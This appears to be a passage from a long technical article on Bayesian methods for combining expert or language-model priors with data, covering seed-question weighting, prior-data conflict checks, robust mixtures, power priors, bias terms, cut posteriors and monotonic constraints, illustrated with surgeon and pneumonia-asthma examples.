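If models differ in quality, seed questions could show which to trust. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, tried this on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and the harder MMLU-Pro. They used 20% of the questions in each subject as seeds and asked each model for a probability for every option. Their weights are simpler than Cooke's, with no quantiles, information score or cut-off:

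weight ∝ exp(average logarithm of the probability given to the right answer)

A model that always assigns 80% probability to the right answer gets twice the weight of one that always assigns it 40%. The weighted average of the models' probabilities determines the panel's answer.

| Panel and exam | Equal weights | Performance weights | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three strong models, MMLU | 93.9% | 94.0% | 93.8% |
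| Three strong models, MMLU-Pro | 86.0% | 88.0% | 87.8% |
| Seven mixed models, MMLU | 92.1% | 94.3% | 93.5% |
| Seven mixed models, MMLU-Pro | 83.8% | 87.8% | 88.0% |

Performance weighting helps mainly because it limits the influence of the panel's weaker members. It helped most when Zheng and Zhang added five artificial experts that gave confident wrong answers in economics. Accuracy in that subject was 67% with equal weights and 89% with performance weights. Without such experts on the panel, an analyst could do almost as well by using the seed questions to pick the best model.

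As with human experts, weights can't remove an error that the whole panel shares. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 91%. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong.

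*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli et al., 2026) infers each model's reliability without seed questions, from how often it agrees with the others. Combining nine small models this way beat the best single one by two percentage points. But the method assumes that the models' errors are independent, so errors that many models share could make those models look reliable.

### Newer models and reasonable uses

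All these tests of priors used models that newer ones have overtaken. Hobor and colleagues tested models from the generation of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and Rezaeimanesh and colleagues used open models with at most 27 billion parameters. Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 and the GPT-6 models may give better priors, especially since larger models did better in earlier generations.

Evidence from other tasks suggests that overconfidence now depends on the model. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 was underconfident when identifying the author of a text, with 27% accuracy and an average stated confidence of 17.5%. One version of Gemini 4 was overconfident, with 17% accuracy and 23% confidence. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) let ChatGPT 5.6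 Sol Ultra choose 100 open mathematical problems that it predicted it could probably settle. Its average predicted success rate was 62%, but its actual success rate was 10%.

Until someone repeats the tests of priors with current models, the centre of a model's prior deserves more trust than its spread. The centre draws on the direction of an effect as reported in many papers, and models often get this direction right. The spread is meant to reflect the model's own error, which can't be determined by asking the model repeatedly or checking whether other models agree. A spread that is too narrow also prevents the data from correcting a bad centre. An analyst can keep the centre and set the spread using questions with known answers or the data at hand.

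A language model's prior can be a reasonable starting point for a small study with clearly named variables, or a draft for an expert to correct. The analyst should count several models as little more than one expert and check how much the result changes without their priors. For a suspected bias such as the one in the pneumonia records, a model can suggest mechanisms to investigate, but its agreement with the records is not independent evidence that the records are right.

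## Conflict rules that give way to the data

A narrow prior centred on the wrong value is hard to correct with data, whether it comes from a language model or a surgeon. Statisticians have developed several rules that weaken such a prior when the data contradict it. These rules assume that the data are noisy but unbiased and that only the expert may be wrong.

### When a wrong prior still helps

A prior can be off-centre and still improve an estimate, because it reduces the influence of noise. Suppose each of n observations varies around the true value with a standard deviation of s, so that their average has a variance of s²/n. The expert's estimate is off by d, and the prior has a standard deviation of t. Precision weighting gives the prior a share s²/(s² + nt²) of the weight and the data the rest. The posterior mean therefore contains a fraction of the expert's error and a fraction of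 the noise:

expected squared error = (s⁴d² + ns²t⁴) / (s² + nt²)²

The data alone have an expected squared error of s²/n. Comparing the two and cancelling terms shows that the prior helps when

n × (d² − 2t²) ≤ s²

Zou and Liu derive this condition for regressions with uncorrelated features. If d² is at most 2t², the left side is never positive, and the prior helps at every sample size. Otherwise it helps up to a crossover point:

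n = s² / (d² − 2t²)

With d = 0.5, t = 0.2 and s = 1, the crossover is 1/(0.25 − 0.08) ≈ 5.9, or about six observations. The expert's estimate on its own would beat the data only up to four observations.

| Observations | Squared error, data alone | With the prior, t = 0.2 | With the prior, t = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.179 | 0.117 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.169 | 0.105 |
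| 20 | 0.050 | 0.087 | 0.043 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0164 | 0.0097 |

The expert in the last column is just as wrong but states twice the uncertainty, and that prior never does worse than the data alone. In general, this is true of any prior where the expert's error is at most 1.4 times the stated standard deviation. A calibrated expert with normally distributed beliefs meets this condition for about 84% of quantities, so most of the damage comes from overconfidence. With t = 0.2, the squared error reaches almost 1.9 times that of the data alone at around 40 observations, before further data make the prior irrelevant.

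In practice d is unknown, and the analyst sees only the gap between the expert's estimate and the data, which also contains noise.

### Checking for prior-data conflict

Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, propose a way to judge that gap. A prior for the true value, together with the known amount of noise, implies a distribution for the average that the analyst will observe. If the prior is normal with mean m, this predictive distribution is also normal with mean m, and its variance is the sum of the prior's variance and the sampling variance. The check measures how far out the observed average x̄ lies:

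z = (x̄ − m) / √(t² + s²/n)

The p-value is the probability that a standard normal variable is at least as far from zero as z. The surgeon expected an average stay of 10 days, with a standard deviation of 2, but the records showed an average of 16, with a standard error of 1. This gives z = 6/√5 ≈ 2.7 and a p-value of 0.007, so the surgeon's beliefs implied less than a 1% chance of a gap at least this large. With a standard error of 3, the same gap would have a p-value of 0.10 and would be unremarkable.

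For other distributions, the analyst calculates the p-value by adding up the probabilities of all outcomes that are no more likely under the prior than the observed one. Evans and Moshonov use a Beta(5, 20) prior, with a mean success rate of 20%. Nine successes in ten trials give a p-value of about 0.0001, while one success gives 0.74.

These checks are becoming routine in drug trials. According to Becaris Publishing, the American drug regulator's 2026 draft guidance asks companies to assess prior-data conflict and to repeat their analyses with other plausible priors. *bayprior* (Penn, 2026) presents software that fits expert priors and flags a conflict when the p-value is below 0.05. The software also reports four other measures of conflict, but Penn points out that all five depend on the same gap between prior and data, relative to the same spreads, so they don't count as separate evidence.

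In small samples, the check misses large errors. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a trial of a drug for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine. The prior for the response rate on placebo, Beta(11, 32), came from eight earlier trials. It had a mean of 26% and the weight of 43 patients, while the new trial had only six patients on placebo. One of them responded. If four had responded (67%), the p-value would still have been 0.052. The check would have flagged a conflict only if five or six had responded.

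A vague prior can avoid conflict because it makes no outcome surprising. In a large sample, the check can find a conflict that hardly affects the result because the data outweigh the prior. Nott, Seah and colleagues (2019), in *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking*, still consider such a conflict worth knowing about because it can reveal a problem with the elicitation. It also indicates how much the exact choice of prior may matter. Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures*, show that for one family of Bayesian methods, small changes to the prior have little effect when there is no conflict but can have a large effect when there is.

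Evans and Moshonov don't prescribe what to do after finding a conflict. One option, described in *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning* (2019), is to try weaker and weaker priors until the conflict disappears. For the surgeon, this would mean raising the prior's standard deviation from 2 to about 2.9 days, which moves the posterior mean from 14.8 to 15.4 days. But the analyst then chooses the prior after seeing the data. Nott and colleagues say the right response depends on why the conflict arose. If the prior came from an earlier experiment whose results turn out to have been misreported, correcting the prior is plainly legitimate. Without such a discovery, it is safer to choose, in advance, a prior whose influence weakens automatically when it conflicts with the data.

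### Heavy tails and mixtures

A normal prior doesn't weaken in this way. Its density falls so steeply away from the centre that its pull on the estimate grows in proportion to the gap between the prior and the data. If the surgeon's records averaged 30 days instead of 16, the normal prior would pull the estimate down by 4 days instead of 1.2. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (Gagnon, 2023) calls the result an "undesirable compromise" because the estimate can fall on values that neither the expert nor the data support.

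Heavy-tailed priors give more probability to values far from the centre. The usual choice is the Student distribution, which looks like a normal distribution near the centre but falls more slowly away from it. When the data are far from the prior's centre, a Student prior is nearly flat where the likelihood is high, so it has little influence there.

Gagnon shows that in regression even this prior still affects the stated uncertainty of all the coefficients, although the effect is small in large samples. Another prior, which matches the normal distribution in the middle and has even heavier tails, loses all influence as the gap grows. Neither works if the conflict arises because the expert gave an absurdly small standard deviation. For that case, Gagnon proposes a prior whose tails don't fall at all. O'Hagan and Pericchi, in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, found that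 the theory's formal proofs did not yet cover models as complex as those analysts routinely use.

The robust mixture makes doubt about the expert explicit. The analyst combines the expert's prior with a vague one:

p(θ) = (1 − w) × expert's prior + w × vague prior

Weber and colleagues interpret w as the prior probability that the source of the informative prior is not relevant to the new data. When the data arrive, Bayes' rule updates this probability along with everything else. Write f for the density that each component's predictive distribution gives to the observed average:

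new w = w × f(vague) / (w × f(vague) + (1 − w) × f(expert))

Suppose the analyst gives the surgeon's prior 80% of the weight and adds a vague prior with the same centre and a standard deviation of 10 days. The vague component predicts an average of 16 days with 6.8 times the density of the surgeon's component. Its weight therefore rises from 20% to 63%. The surgeon's component has a posterior mean of 14.8 days and the vague one 15.9, so the mixture gives

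0.37 × 14.8 + 0.63 × 15.9 ≈ 15.5 days

The next table compares the posterior means for different averages in the records, each with a standard error of 1. The Student prior has the same centre as the surgeon's prior, a scale of 2, and 4 degrees of freedom, which control how heavy its tails are.

| Average in the records | Normal prior | Student prior | Robust mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
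| 16 | 14.8 | 15.4 | 15.5 |
| 30 | 26.0 | 29.8 | 29.8 |

All three use the surgeon's knowledge when it roughly agrees with the records, but only the normal prior still relies on it when the records are 20 days away. The mixture's spread also reflects the disagreement. At an average of 16 days, its posterior standard deviation is 1.1 days, more than the 0.89 days from the normal prior and slightly more than the standard error of the data alone.

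### How vague the vague component should be

Making the vague component too wide can keep the mixture from giving way to the data. With a standard deviation of 1,000 days, the vague prior spreads its probability so thinly that it gives almost none to values near 16. Its weight then falls from 20% to 2%, and the posterior mean goes back to 14.8. The posterior still relies on the surgeon's judgment because the vague prior predicted the data even worse. This is known as Lindley's paradox.

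*On the interplay between prior weight and variance of the robustification component* (Ratta, Saint-Hilary and colleagues, 2025) shows the consequences in a hypothetical trial with 150 treated patients and 50 controls. The analyst uses a prior on the controls that carries as much information as 100 patients. If the vague component is almost infinitely wide, the mixture never discounts that prior, however strongly the new controls contradict it. Once the controls do half a standard deviation of individual outcomes better than the prior implies, a trial of a useless drug is almost certain to succeed.

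A common alternative is a vague component with the weight of a single patient. It gives way to moderate conflicts, but it is a normal prior, so its pull grows with the gap between it and the data and can eventually cause the same false successes. Ratta and colleagues recommend choosing the width and weight together. In the surgeon's case, a mixture whose vague component has a standard deviation of 1,000 days and a w of about 95% gives nearly the same answers as the original mixture near the surgeon's estimate and the records. But a w of 95% no longer looks like modest doubt about the surgeon, so an analyst who asks an expert or a committee to choose w should also show them the resulting estimates.

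*Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) describes another method, which uses the data to choose w, the weight on the vague component. It sets w to the smallest value that brings the conflict check's p-value up to 0.05. With the 10-day component, w is about 8% in the surgeon's case, and the estimate becomes 15.2 days. This keeps more of the surgeon's knowledge but uses the data twice, to choose the prior and to update it.

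A mixture is usually still safer than a rule that accepts or rejects a prior outright. In Zou and Liu's audit of language models, the mixture was at most 7.5% worse than the best option on external datasets, while an all-or-nothing rule was up to 13.9% worse.

### Power priors

A power prior weakens information from the start, whether or not a conflict appears. Statisticians developed it for data from earlier studies, whose likelihood they raise to a power *a* between 0 and 1. For normal data, this divides the variance by *a*. At *a* = 1, old observations count as much as new ones, and at *a* = 0 they don't count.

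The same idea works for an expert if the analyst treats the expert's prior as imaginary data. Individual stays in the clinic have a standard deviation of 5 days, so the surgeon's prior carries as much information as 5²/2² ≈ 6 patients. Setting a to 0.25 reduces this to about 1.6 patients and doubles the prior's standard deviation to 4 days. The estimate is then 15.6 days. But if a is fixed, the surgeon's prior is weakened just as much when it agrees with the records.

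An analyst can give *a* its own prior and let the data update it, but the update can be small even when the datasets agree. In *Normalized power priors always discount historical data*, Pawel, Aust and colleagues (2022) used two trials comparing the same antibiotics, with risk ratios of 1.16 and 1.17. The distribution of *a* hardly changed from its uniform prior. Even if the estimates agreed exactly and both trials grew without limit, the mean of *a* would rise only from 0.5 to 0.6.

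Two studies provide only one comparison, however many patients each contains, so agreement between them could be a coincidence. Pawel and colleagues show that strong enough conflict can push a towards zero, but only slowly. When the old estimate is three of its own standard errors from a perfectly precise new one, the distribution of a has only a slight peak at about 0.1. As both studies gain more data, however, any discrepancy eventually drives a to zero, according to a result cited in *ANPP* (2024). A difference too small to matter in practice could then remove useful information.

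Pawel and colleagues suggest fixing *a* using outside knowledge about how similar the studies are, or giving it a prior that favours high values. *On regional treatment effect assessment using robust MAP priors* (2026) reports that analysts often combine a power prior with a vague component so that the prior can also react to a conflict.

### Letting the data set the prior's spread

When an expert gives estimates for several quantities, their errors provide more evidence about how far to trust the expert. The analyst can keep the centres, ignore the stated uncertainties and fit one common spread. With equally precise and uncorrelated estimates from the data, Zou and Liu give the formula

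t² = average of (data's estimate − expert's centre)² − s²/n

or zero if the result is negative. Subtracting s²/n removes the part of the gaps that noise alone would produce.

Suppose an expert estimates five effects, and the data's estimates have standard errors of 0.2, so s²/n is 0.04. If the expert's estimate and the data's estimate differ by 0.2 for every effect, the average squared gap is also 0.04 and t is zero. The posterior equals the expert's centres, because noise could explain all the disagreement. If one gap is 1 instead, the average rises to 0.232 and t² to 0.192. The data then get 0.192/0.232 = 83% of the weight for all five effects, including the four on which the expert may be right.

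For at least five such effects, this method has a lower expected total squared error than the data alone, whatever the true values are. The guarantee applies to the total, so the estimate of a single effect can get worse. The method also isn't guaranteed to do better than other priors, such as one centred on zero. With only one quantity, the fitted spread depends on a single gap. In the surgeon's case, the spread would be √(36 − 1) ≈ 5.9 days and the estimate 15.8 days, so the surgeon's opinion would have almost no effect.

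### When the expert is right and the data are biased

Gagnon states that the analysis assumes "the data can be trusted". This assumption fails in the pneumonia case, so rules that give way to the data do harm there.

Suppose the true death rate of asthmatics treated at home is 30%, and the lung specialist's prior for it is Beta(6, 14), which has a mean of 30%. The hospital's records contain 100 asthmatics, nearly all of whom received intensive care, and six of the 100 died. An analyst who overlooks the difference in treatment runs the conflict check. The normal formula gives a z of about 2.3 and a p-value of 0.02, so the check flags a conflict.

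Updating the specialist's prior in the ordinary way gives Beta(12, 108), with a mean of 10%. A robust mixture with 20% of its weight on a uniform prior does worse, because the uniform component's weight rises to 59% and the estimated death rate falls to 8%. The specialist was exactly right, but the mixture discarded more of that knowledge because the records were so misleading.

Evans and Moshonov tell analysts to check the statistical model of the data before checking the prior, and from then on they assume the model is correct. The first check wouldn't help here, because six deaths among 100 patients are consistent with independent patients and a 6% risk. The records describe patients who received a different treatment, but an analyst can't tell that from the number of deaths.

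The conflict check can show that the prior and the data disagree, but not which is wrong. Its users often conclude that the prior is. *Confidence, Statistical Evidence and Relative Belief* (2026), which applies the check to a problem in particle physics, takes a small p-value as a sign that the true value lies in the tails of the prior. That follows only if the data measure the right quantity. In the asthma example they don't, and the true value is at the centre of the prior.

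Andrade and Omey (2012), in *Modelling conflicting information using subexponential distributions and related classes*, describe heavy tails as a way to resolve conflicts in favour of whichever source the analyst considers more credible. If the data's error distribution has heavy tails and the expert's prior is normal, a large gap between the two sources reduces the data's influence rather than the expert's. The analyst has to decide which source should give way before either formula can settle a conflict. In the pneumonia case, the reason to protect the specialist's claim comes from knowing who went to intensive care.

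## Keeping misleading data from overwriting expert knowledge

In the asthma example, 100 misleading records pulled the estimate from a correct prior of 30% down to 10%, and more records of the same kind would pull it further. The normal formulas show how far. Suppose the lung specialist judges how asthma changes the log odds of dying from pneumonia among patients who get the same care, and gives a prior with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2. An effect of 0.3 multiplies the odds of death by 1.35. In the hospital's records, where asthmatics went straight to intensive care, the estimated effect is −0.4, with a sampling variance of 0.004. An effect of −0.4 multiplies the odds by 0.67.

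The prior has a precision of 1/0.04 = 25 and the records have a precision of 1/0.004 = 250, so the posterior mean is

(25 × 0.3 + 250 × (−0.4)) / 275 ≈ −0.34

The posterior standard deviation is 0.06, which leaves almost no probability that asthma is harmful. This would happen even if the specialist's estimate of 0.3 were exactly right. With ten times as many records, the posterior mean would be −0.39, and with unlimited records it would be −0.4, the biased value. A more confident specialist would only delay this. With a prior standard deviation of 0.05, the posterior mean is 0.03 on the current records, but it would fall to −0.30 with ten times as many.

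The formula goes wrong because it treats the records as measurements of the effect itself. Nott, Drovandi and Frazier (2023), in *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models*, call a model misspecified when the analyst is unwilling to act as if it were correct. They doubt that an ordinary Bayesian analysis is very meaningful when the misspecification is serious, unless part of the model is still sound.

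### A bias term

The mildest remedy is to write the suspicion into the model as a bias term, an explicit quantity for how far the records are off target:

estimate from the records = effect + bias + noise

The bias gets its own prior. Suppose for now that this prior is centred on zero with a standard deviation of B. If bias and noise are independent, their variances add up, so the estimate varies around the true effect with a variance of B² + s², where s² is the sampling variance. Therefore

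precision of the records = 1 / (B² + s²) < 1 / B²

More records shrink s² but leave B² alone. With B = 0.5, the precision can never exceed 4, compared with 25 for the specialist's prior. For the present records it is 1/0.254 ≈ 3.9, and the posterior mean becomes

(25 × 0.3 + 3.9 × (−0.4)) / 28.9 ≈ 0.20

| Amount of data | Posterior mean, ordinary prior | Posterior mean, bias term with B = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
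| 1% of the records | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 10% of the records | −0.05 | 0.22 |
| All the records | −0.34 | 0.20 |
| Ten times as many | −0.39 | 0.20 |
| Unlimited | −0.40 | 0.20 |

The loss of information is easier to judge as a number of deaths. When deaths are rare, the sampling variance of a log odds ratio is roughly one over the number of deaths in one group plus one over the number in the other. A variance of 0.004 corresponds to about 500 deaths in each group, and a variance of 0.254 to about eight. Someone who gives the bias a standard deviation of 0.5 is therefore treating the whole database as about as informative as an unbiased comparison with eight deaths per group. B is too large if that number seems too low. If the number seems right, a small study without the suspected bias would add as much information as the database does.

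### Why the data can't settle the size of the bias

The records measure only the sum of the effect and the bias. Their estimate is 0.7 below the specialist's, and the formula divides this gap in proportion to the variances of the prior (0.04), the bias (0.25) and the noise (0.004). About 14% of the gap goes into revising the effect, 85% into the bias and 1% into the noise. More data remove the noise but don't change the ratio of 0.04 to 0.25, which comes entirely from the stated priors, so the records can't correct a specialist who is wrong about the bias.

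Greenland (2010) concludes in *Relaxation Penalties and Priors for Plausible Modeling of Nonidentified Bias Sources* that leaving out the bias term is a strong assumption, equivalent to a prior that puts all its probability on a bias of exactly zero. Few people who know how hospitals collect data would defend that prior. He also concludes that, because the primary data can't test any choice of B, each result is only one example from a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation over a range of plausible assumptions. Greenland adds that in such settings nobody can guarantee that the posterior is more accurate than the prior.

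For the specialist, the sensitivity analysis looks like this:

| Standard deviation of the bias | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Probability that asthma raises the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.34 | 0.06 | below 0.1% |
| 0.1 | −0.22 | 0.10 | 2% |
| 0.2 | −0.03 | 0.14 | 41% |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 86% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 92% |

The posterior mean changes sign when B is about 0.22. A committee deciding about admissions can then narrow its debate to whether early intensive care could plausibly have shifted the log odds by more than that. The last row also shows that an expert can abuse the method by choosing a B large enough to preserve their opinion whatever the data show.

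Records from more hospitals help only if their biases differ. In *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data*, Wu, Salazar and colleagues (2026) analyse a model in which each study's bias is a separate draw from a common distribution. If that distribution has a mean of zero, the biases cancel out and the error vanishes as studies accumulate. With B = 0.5, ten hospitals could then reach a combined precision of up to 40, more than the specialist's 25. But if every hospital sends asthmatics to intensive care, the biases all run in the same direction, so their mean isn't zero and they don't cancel out.

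Estimating the mean of the biases from the same records makes the posterior too narrow. Wu and colleagues prove this for a model that combines biased studies with a small randomized experiment, and the algebra is the same when an expert's prior replaces the experiment. The estimated mean absorbs the entire gap between the records and the specialist's estimate, so the posterior mean stays at the specialist's 0.3 while the posterior spread shrinks. Suppose each of ten hospitals has a sampling variance of 0.04, and the fitted variance of the biases is 0.01. The precision then rises from 25 to 25 + 10/0.05 = 225, and the standard deviation falls from 0.2 to 0.07. The specialist looks three times as certain as before, even though the records provide no test of the estimate.

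### Eliciting the size of a bias

Estimates of the bias therefore have to come from somewhere else, often from experts. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, developed a procedure for this and tried it on eight studies of anti-D immunoglobulin. Doctors give this blood product to Rhesus-negative pregnant women to prevent antibodies that could harm a later baby. Only one of the eight was a randomized trial.

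For each study, the assessors first wrote a short protocol for an ideal version of it. Differences between the real study and the ideal one were internal biases, such as a control group from an earlier decade. Differences between the ideal study and the question at hand were external biases, such as another dose or population. After filling in checklists together, four assessors worked separately. For each bias, they considered what effect the study might appear to show if the treatment did nothing, and marked a range they judged twice as likely to contain the answer as to miss it. The analysis treats this 67% range as one standard deviation on either side of the mean, on a logarithmic scale.

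Asked the same kind of question, the lung specialist might say that if asthma itself made no difference, early intensive care could make the odds ratio look like anything from 0.4 to 0.8. The logarithms are −0.92 and −0.22, so the bias has a mean of −0.57 and a standard deviation of 0.35. Subtracting the mean bias changes the estimate from the records to −0.4 + 0.57 = 0.17, and the posterior mean becomes 0.27. A bias prior with a non-zero mean shifts the estimate from the records as well as reducing its weight. This makes the prior more useful when the expert knows the direction of the bias, but it also increases the danger if the expert only thinks they know it.

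In the anti-D review, the most precise study lost the most precision after adjustment. Its standard error almost doubled, which is like losing three-quarters of its events. Across all eight studies, the odds ratio went from 0.28 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.46) to 0.25 (0.11 to 0.56), and the variance almost tripled. The adjusted results still supported the treatment's effectiveness, but the four assessors were the paper's own authors, and other assessors might have marked different ranges.

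Experts who already know a study's result can let their views of it affect their estimate of its bias. Someone who dislikes an estimate of −0.4 can easily come up with a bias of −0.7. Turner and colleagues warn assessors not to base their ranges on the observed effects, and they suggest judging external biases without seeing the results. Hiding the results is harder for internal biases, since people who work in the field may have read the studies. *Evidence synthesis and decision modelling to support complex decisions*, an analysis of flu drugs for pandemic stockpiles, used five reviewers with no connection to the study they were judging.

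Turner, Rhodes and colleagues (2020), in *Agreement was moderate between data-based and opinion-based assessments of biases*, tested expert judgments of bias by giving six methodologists 101 pairs of clinical trials. A statistical model, fitted to 228 meta-analyses, had rated one trial in each pair as the most biased in its group and the other as the least biased. In 68% of the judgments, the experts considered both trials equally biased. When they chose one, they agreed with the model 79% of the time about blinding and about whether staff could foresee the next patient's treatment. For the randomization method and missing outcomes, agreement was only 59% and 56%, little better than chance. The model's ratings are also estimates, so not every disagreement is an expert's mistake, but the results don't support a narrow prior on the bias of a single study.

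Showing experts the average biases from earlier research may help. *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta-analysis* reports that experts who saw such data gave much more consistent answers than those who judged independently. Some of that consistency could come from anchoring, which makes experts agree without making them more accurate.

### Measuring bias where the true effect is zero

An analyst can sometimes measure the bias by applying the same method to cases where the true effect is known. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (2022) identified 93 negative controls, which are outcomes that an H1N1 flu vaccine shouldn't affect, including bruised toes and hepatitis C. If vaccinated people seem to bruise their toes more often than chance would explain, the study design is producing a false effect. One control is little evidence of the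 overall bias, but the mean and spread of the false effects across all 93 provide a prior for it.

Wu and colleagues show that this solves the problem they identified if the negative controls have the same distribution of biases as the studies of interest. Researchers can then estimate the mean and variance of that distribution from the controls, and the combined estimate approaches the true effect as the numbers of studies and controls grow.

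For asthma, a hospital could look for patients who were diagnosed with asthma but whose later tests ruled it out. Doctors would have sent them to intensive care like real asthmatics, so any survival advantage over other patients would come from the treatment. If their log odds of death were 0.65 lower, the corrected effect of asthma would be −0.4 + 0.65 = 0.25. If they had no survival advantage, that would be evidence against the specialist's intensive care explanation.

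The weak point is the assumption that the bias is the same in both groups, since doctors may have worried less about patients whose asthma was doubtful. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* (2021) found in simulations that using negative controls made 95% intervals contain the true effect more often under most kinds of bias, but corrected the estimates themselves inconsistently. Negative controls may therefore be a better guide to B than to the mean bias.

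### Cutting feedback

A bias term still lets the records have some influence on the estimated effect, but cutting feedback removes it. The analyst divides the model into parts, called modules, and estimates a trusted module without letting a suspect one affect it. *A General Framework for Cutting Feedback within Modularised Bayesian Inference* (Liu and Goudie, 2024) gives the example of a large health study that records only a rough substitute for people's exposure to some hazard, and a small, more careful study that records both the substitute and the real exposure. The small study should determine how the two are related, but in an ordinary analysis the large study also influences that relationship.

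Let x be the trusted data and y the suspect data. The quantity θ₁ appears in both modules and θ₂ only in the suspect one. Frazier and Nott (2023), in *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference*, write the two versions as

ordinary posterior: p(θ₁ | x, y) × p(θ₂ | y, θ₁)

cut posterior: p(θ₁ | x) × p(θ₂ | y, θ₁)

Only the first factor changes. A program draws a value of θ₁ using the trusted data alone, estimates θ₂ from the suspect data given that value, and repeats this many times. The estimate of θ₂ therefore reflects the uncertainty about θ₁, but the suspect data don't affect the estimate of θ₁. Liu and Goudie prove that, of all distributions that block feedback in this way, the cut posterior is the closest to the original model. They also warn that the samplers in WinBUGS, an older statistics program, may not produce the distribution the formula defines.

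For asthma, θ₁ could be the death rate of asthmatics treated at home, and θ₂ the reduction achieved by early intensive care. The trusted module would contain the specialist's Beta(3, 7) prior and data on the 20 asthmatics who stayed at home, which together put the death rate at about 17%. Hospital records, however many there are, cannot change that estimate and affect only θ₂. If 6% of the asthmatics in intensive care died, early treatment appears to cut the risk by almost two-thirds.

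Frazier and Nott give an example with real data from 13 countries. One module uses surveys to estimate the prevalence of high-risk types of the virus HPV among women. The other relates these estimates to cervical cancer rates through a regression that fits poorly. In the ordinary analysis, the cancer data shift the prevalence estimates to improve the regression's fit. With the cut, the prevalence estimates come from the surveys alone, and the estimated relationship between the virus and cancer is very different. Frazier and Nott also prove that when the suspect module is badly wrong, the cut posterior for θ₁ converges to the true value as data accumulate, while the ordinary posterior converges to a wrong one.

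That proof assumes that the trusted module is correct and that its data keep growing. If the module contains little besides an expert's opinion, the cut prevents data from correcting that opinion, and any error in it spreads to θ₂. If the true death rate at home were 30%, early treatment would cut the risk by 80%, not two-thirds. Adding even a few unbiased cases to the trusted module provides a check on the expert's opinion. The analyst should also report the ordinary posterior next to the cut one, so that readers can see how much the results depend on the decision to distrust the records.

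### Partial cuts

A complete cut wastes information if the suspect module is only slightly wrong. Semi-modular inference therefore reduces its influence on θ₁ without removing it. Kock, Frazier and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Modular Inference for Copula Models with Potentially Misspecified Marginals*, describe the usual version, which raises the likelihood of the suspect data to a power g between 0 and 1 when estimating θ₁:

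p(θ₁ | x, y) ∝ p(θ₁) × p(x | θ₁) × ∫ p(y | θ₁, θ₂)^g × p(θ₂ | θ₁) dθ₂

Setting g = 0 gives the cut posterior, and g = 1 gives the ordinary one. The power prior discounts earlier studies in the same way. In the specialist's example with normal distributions, if the model treats the records as direct measurements of the effect, setting g = 0.1 has the same result as keeping a tenth of the records. The posterior mean is then −0.05, and at g = 0.01 it is 0.24. Unlike the bias term, a fixed g sets no upper limit on the precision of the records, so if the hospital keeps collecting data, the posterior mean will eventually approach −0.4 even at g = 0.01.

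The choice of g is a trade-off between bias and variance. Frazier and Nott prove that, in large samples with mild misspecification, their version of a partial cut has a lower expected error than a complete cut. They choose the degree of influence using a loss function that reflects the purpose of the analysis. Kock and colleagues give each suspect module its own degree of influence and choose the values with a search algorithm. With six modules, there are 64 possible combinations of complete cuts, but a search over continuous values doesn't have to try them all. In a simulation in which one of two modules was wrong, a partial cut did better than a complete cut or no cut. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) treats such settings as unknown quantities to infer.

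Any automatic method for choosing g needs a criterion that doesn't contain the suspected bias. If the algorithm chooses g by how well the model predicts held-out hospital records, it will favour a g close to 1, because the held-out asthmatics went to intensive care too. The 20 patients treated at home would be a better test set, though 20 is too few to distinguish a g of 0.05 from one of 0.1.

### Forcing the risk to rise

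A constraint on the fitted model rules out some results regardless of the data. A common constraint is monotonicity, under which the prediction can only rise, or only fall, as a variable increases. For example, Vallon and colleagues constrained their prostate cancer model so that predicted survival could not improve with tumour stage.

Isotonic regression can impose such a rule by replacing the original curve with the closest curve that never falls. Suppose a model's risk scores for three increasing ranges of body temperature are 0.9, 0.6 and 1.0, based on 30, 10 and 5 patients. The second score breaks the rule because it is lower than the first, so the procedure replaces both with their weighted average, (30 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.6)/40 = 0.825. The third score stays at 1.0 because it is already higher.

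If the records suggest that a yes-or-no feature such as asthma lowers the risk, and the constraint forbids this, the closest permitted answer is that asthma has no effect. The constraint includes the specialist's knowledge of the effect's direction but not its size, so the estimate is 0, not 0.3. If the constraint were wrong and asthma really lowered the log odds by 0.4, the estimate would still be 0, and the model would be off by 0.4 however many patients the hospital added.

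### Editing a fitted model

Experts can also change a model directly after training, provided they can see how it works. Generalized additive models make this possible because each feature contributes its own curve to the prediction:

log odds of death = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + …

An expert can redraw one curve without changing the others. Wang, Kale and colleagues built GAM Changer, a program for making such edits, and used it on a model trained on the 14,199 pneumonia patients (*Interpretability, Then What?*, 2022). After discussing the edits with a physician and two colleagues, a machine learning researcher made them while the program displayed the model's accuracy on 5,000 of the patients.

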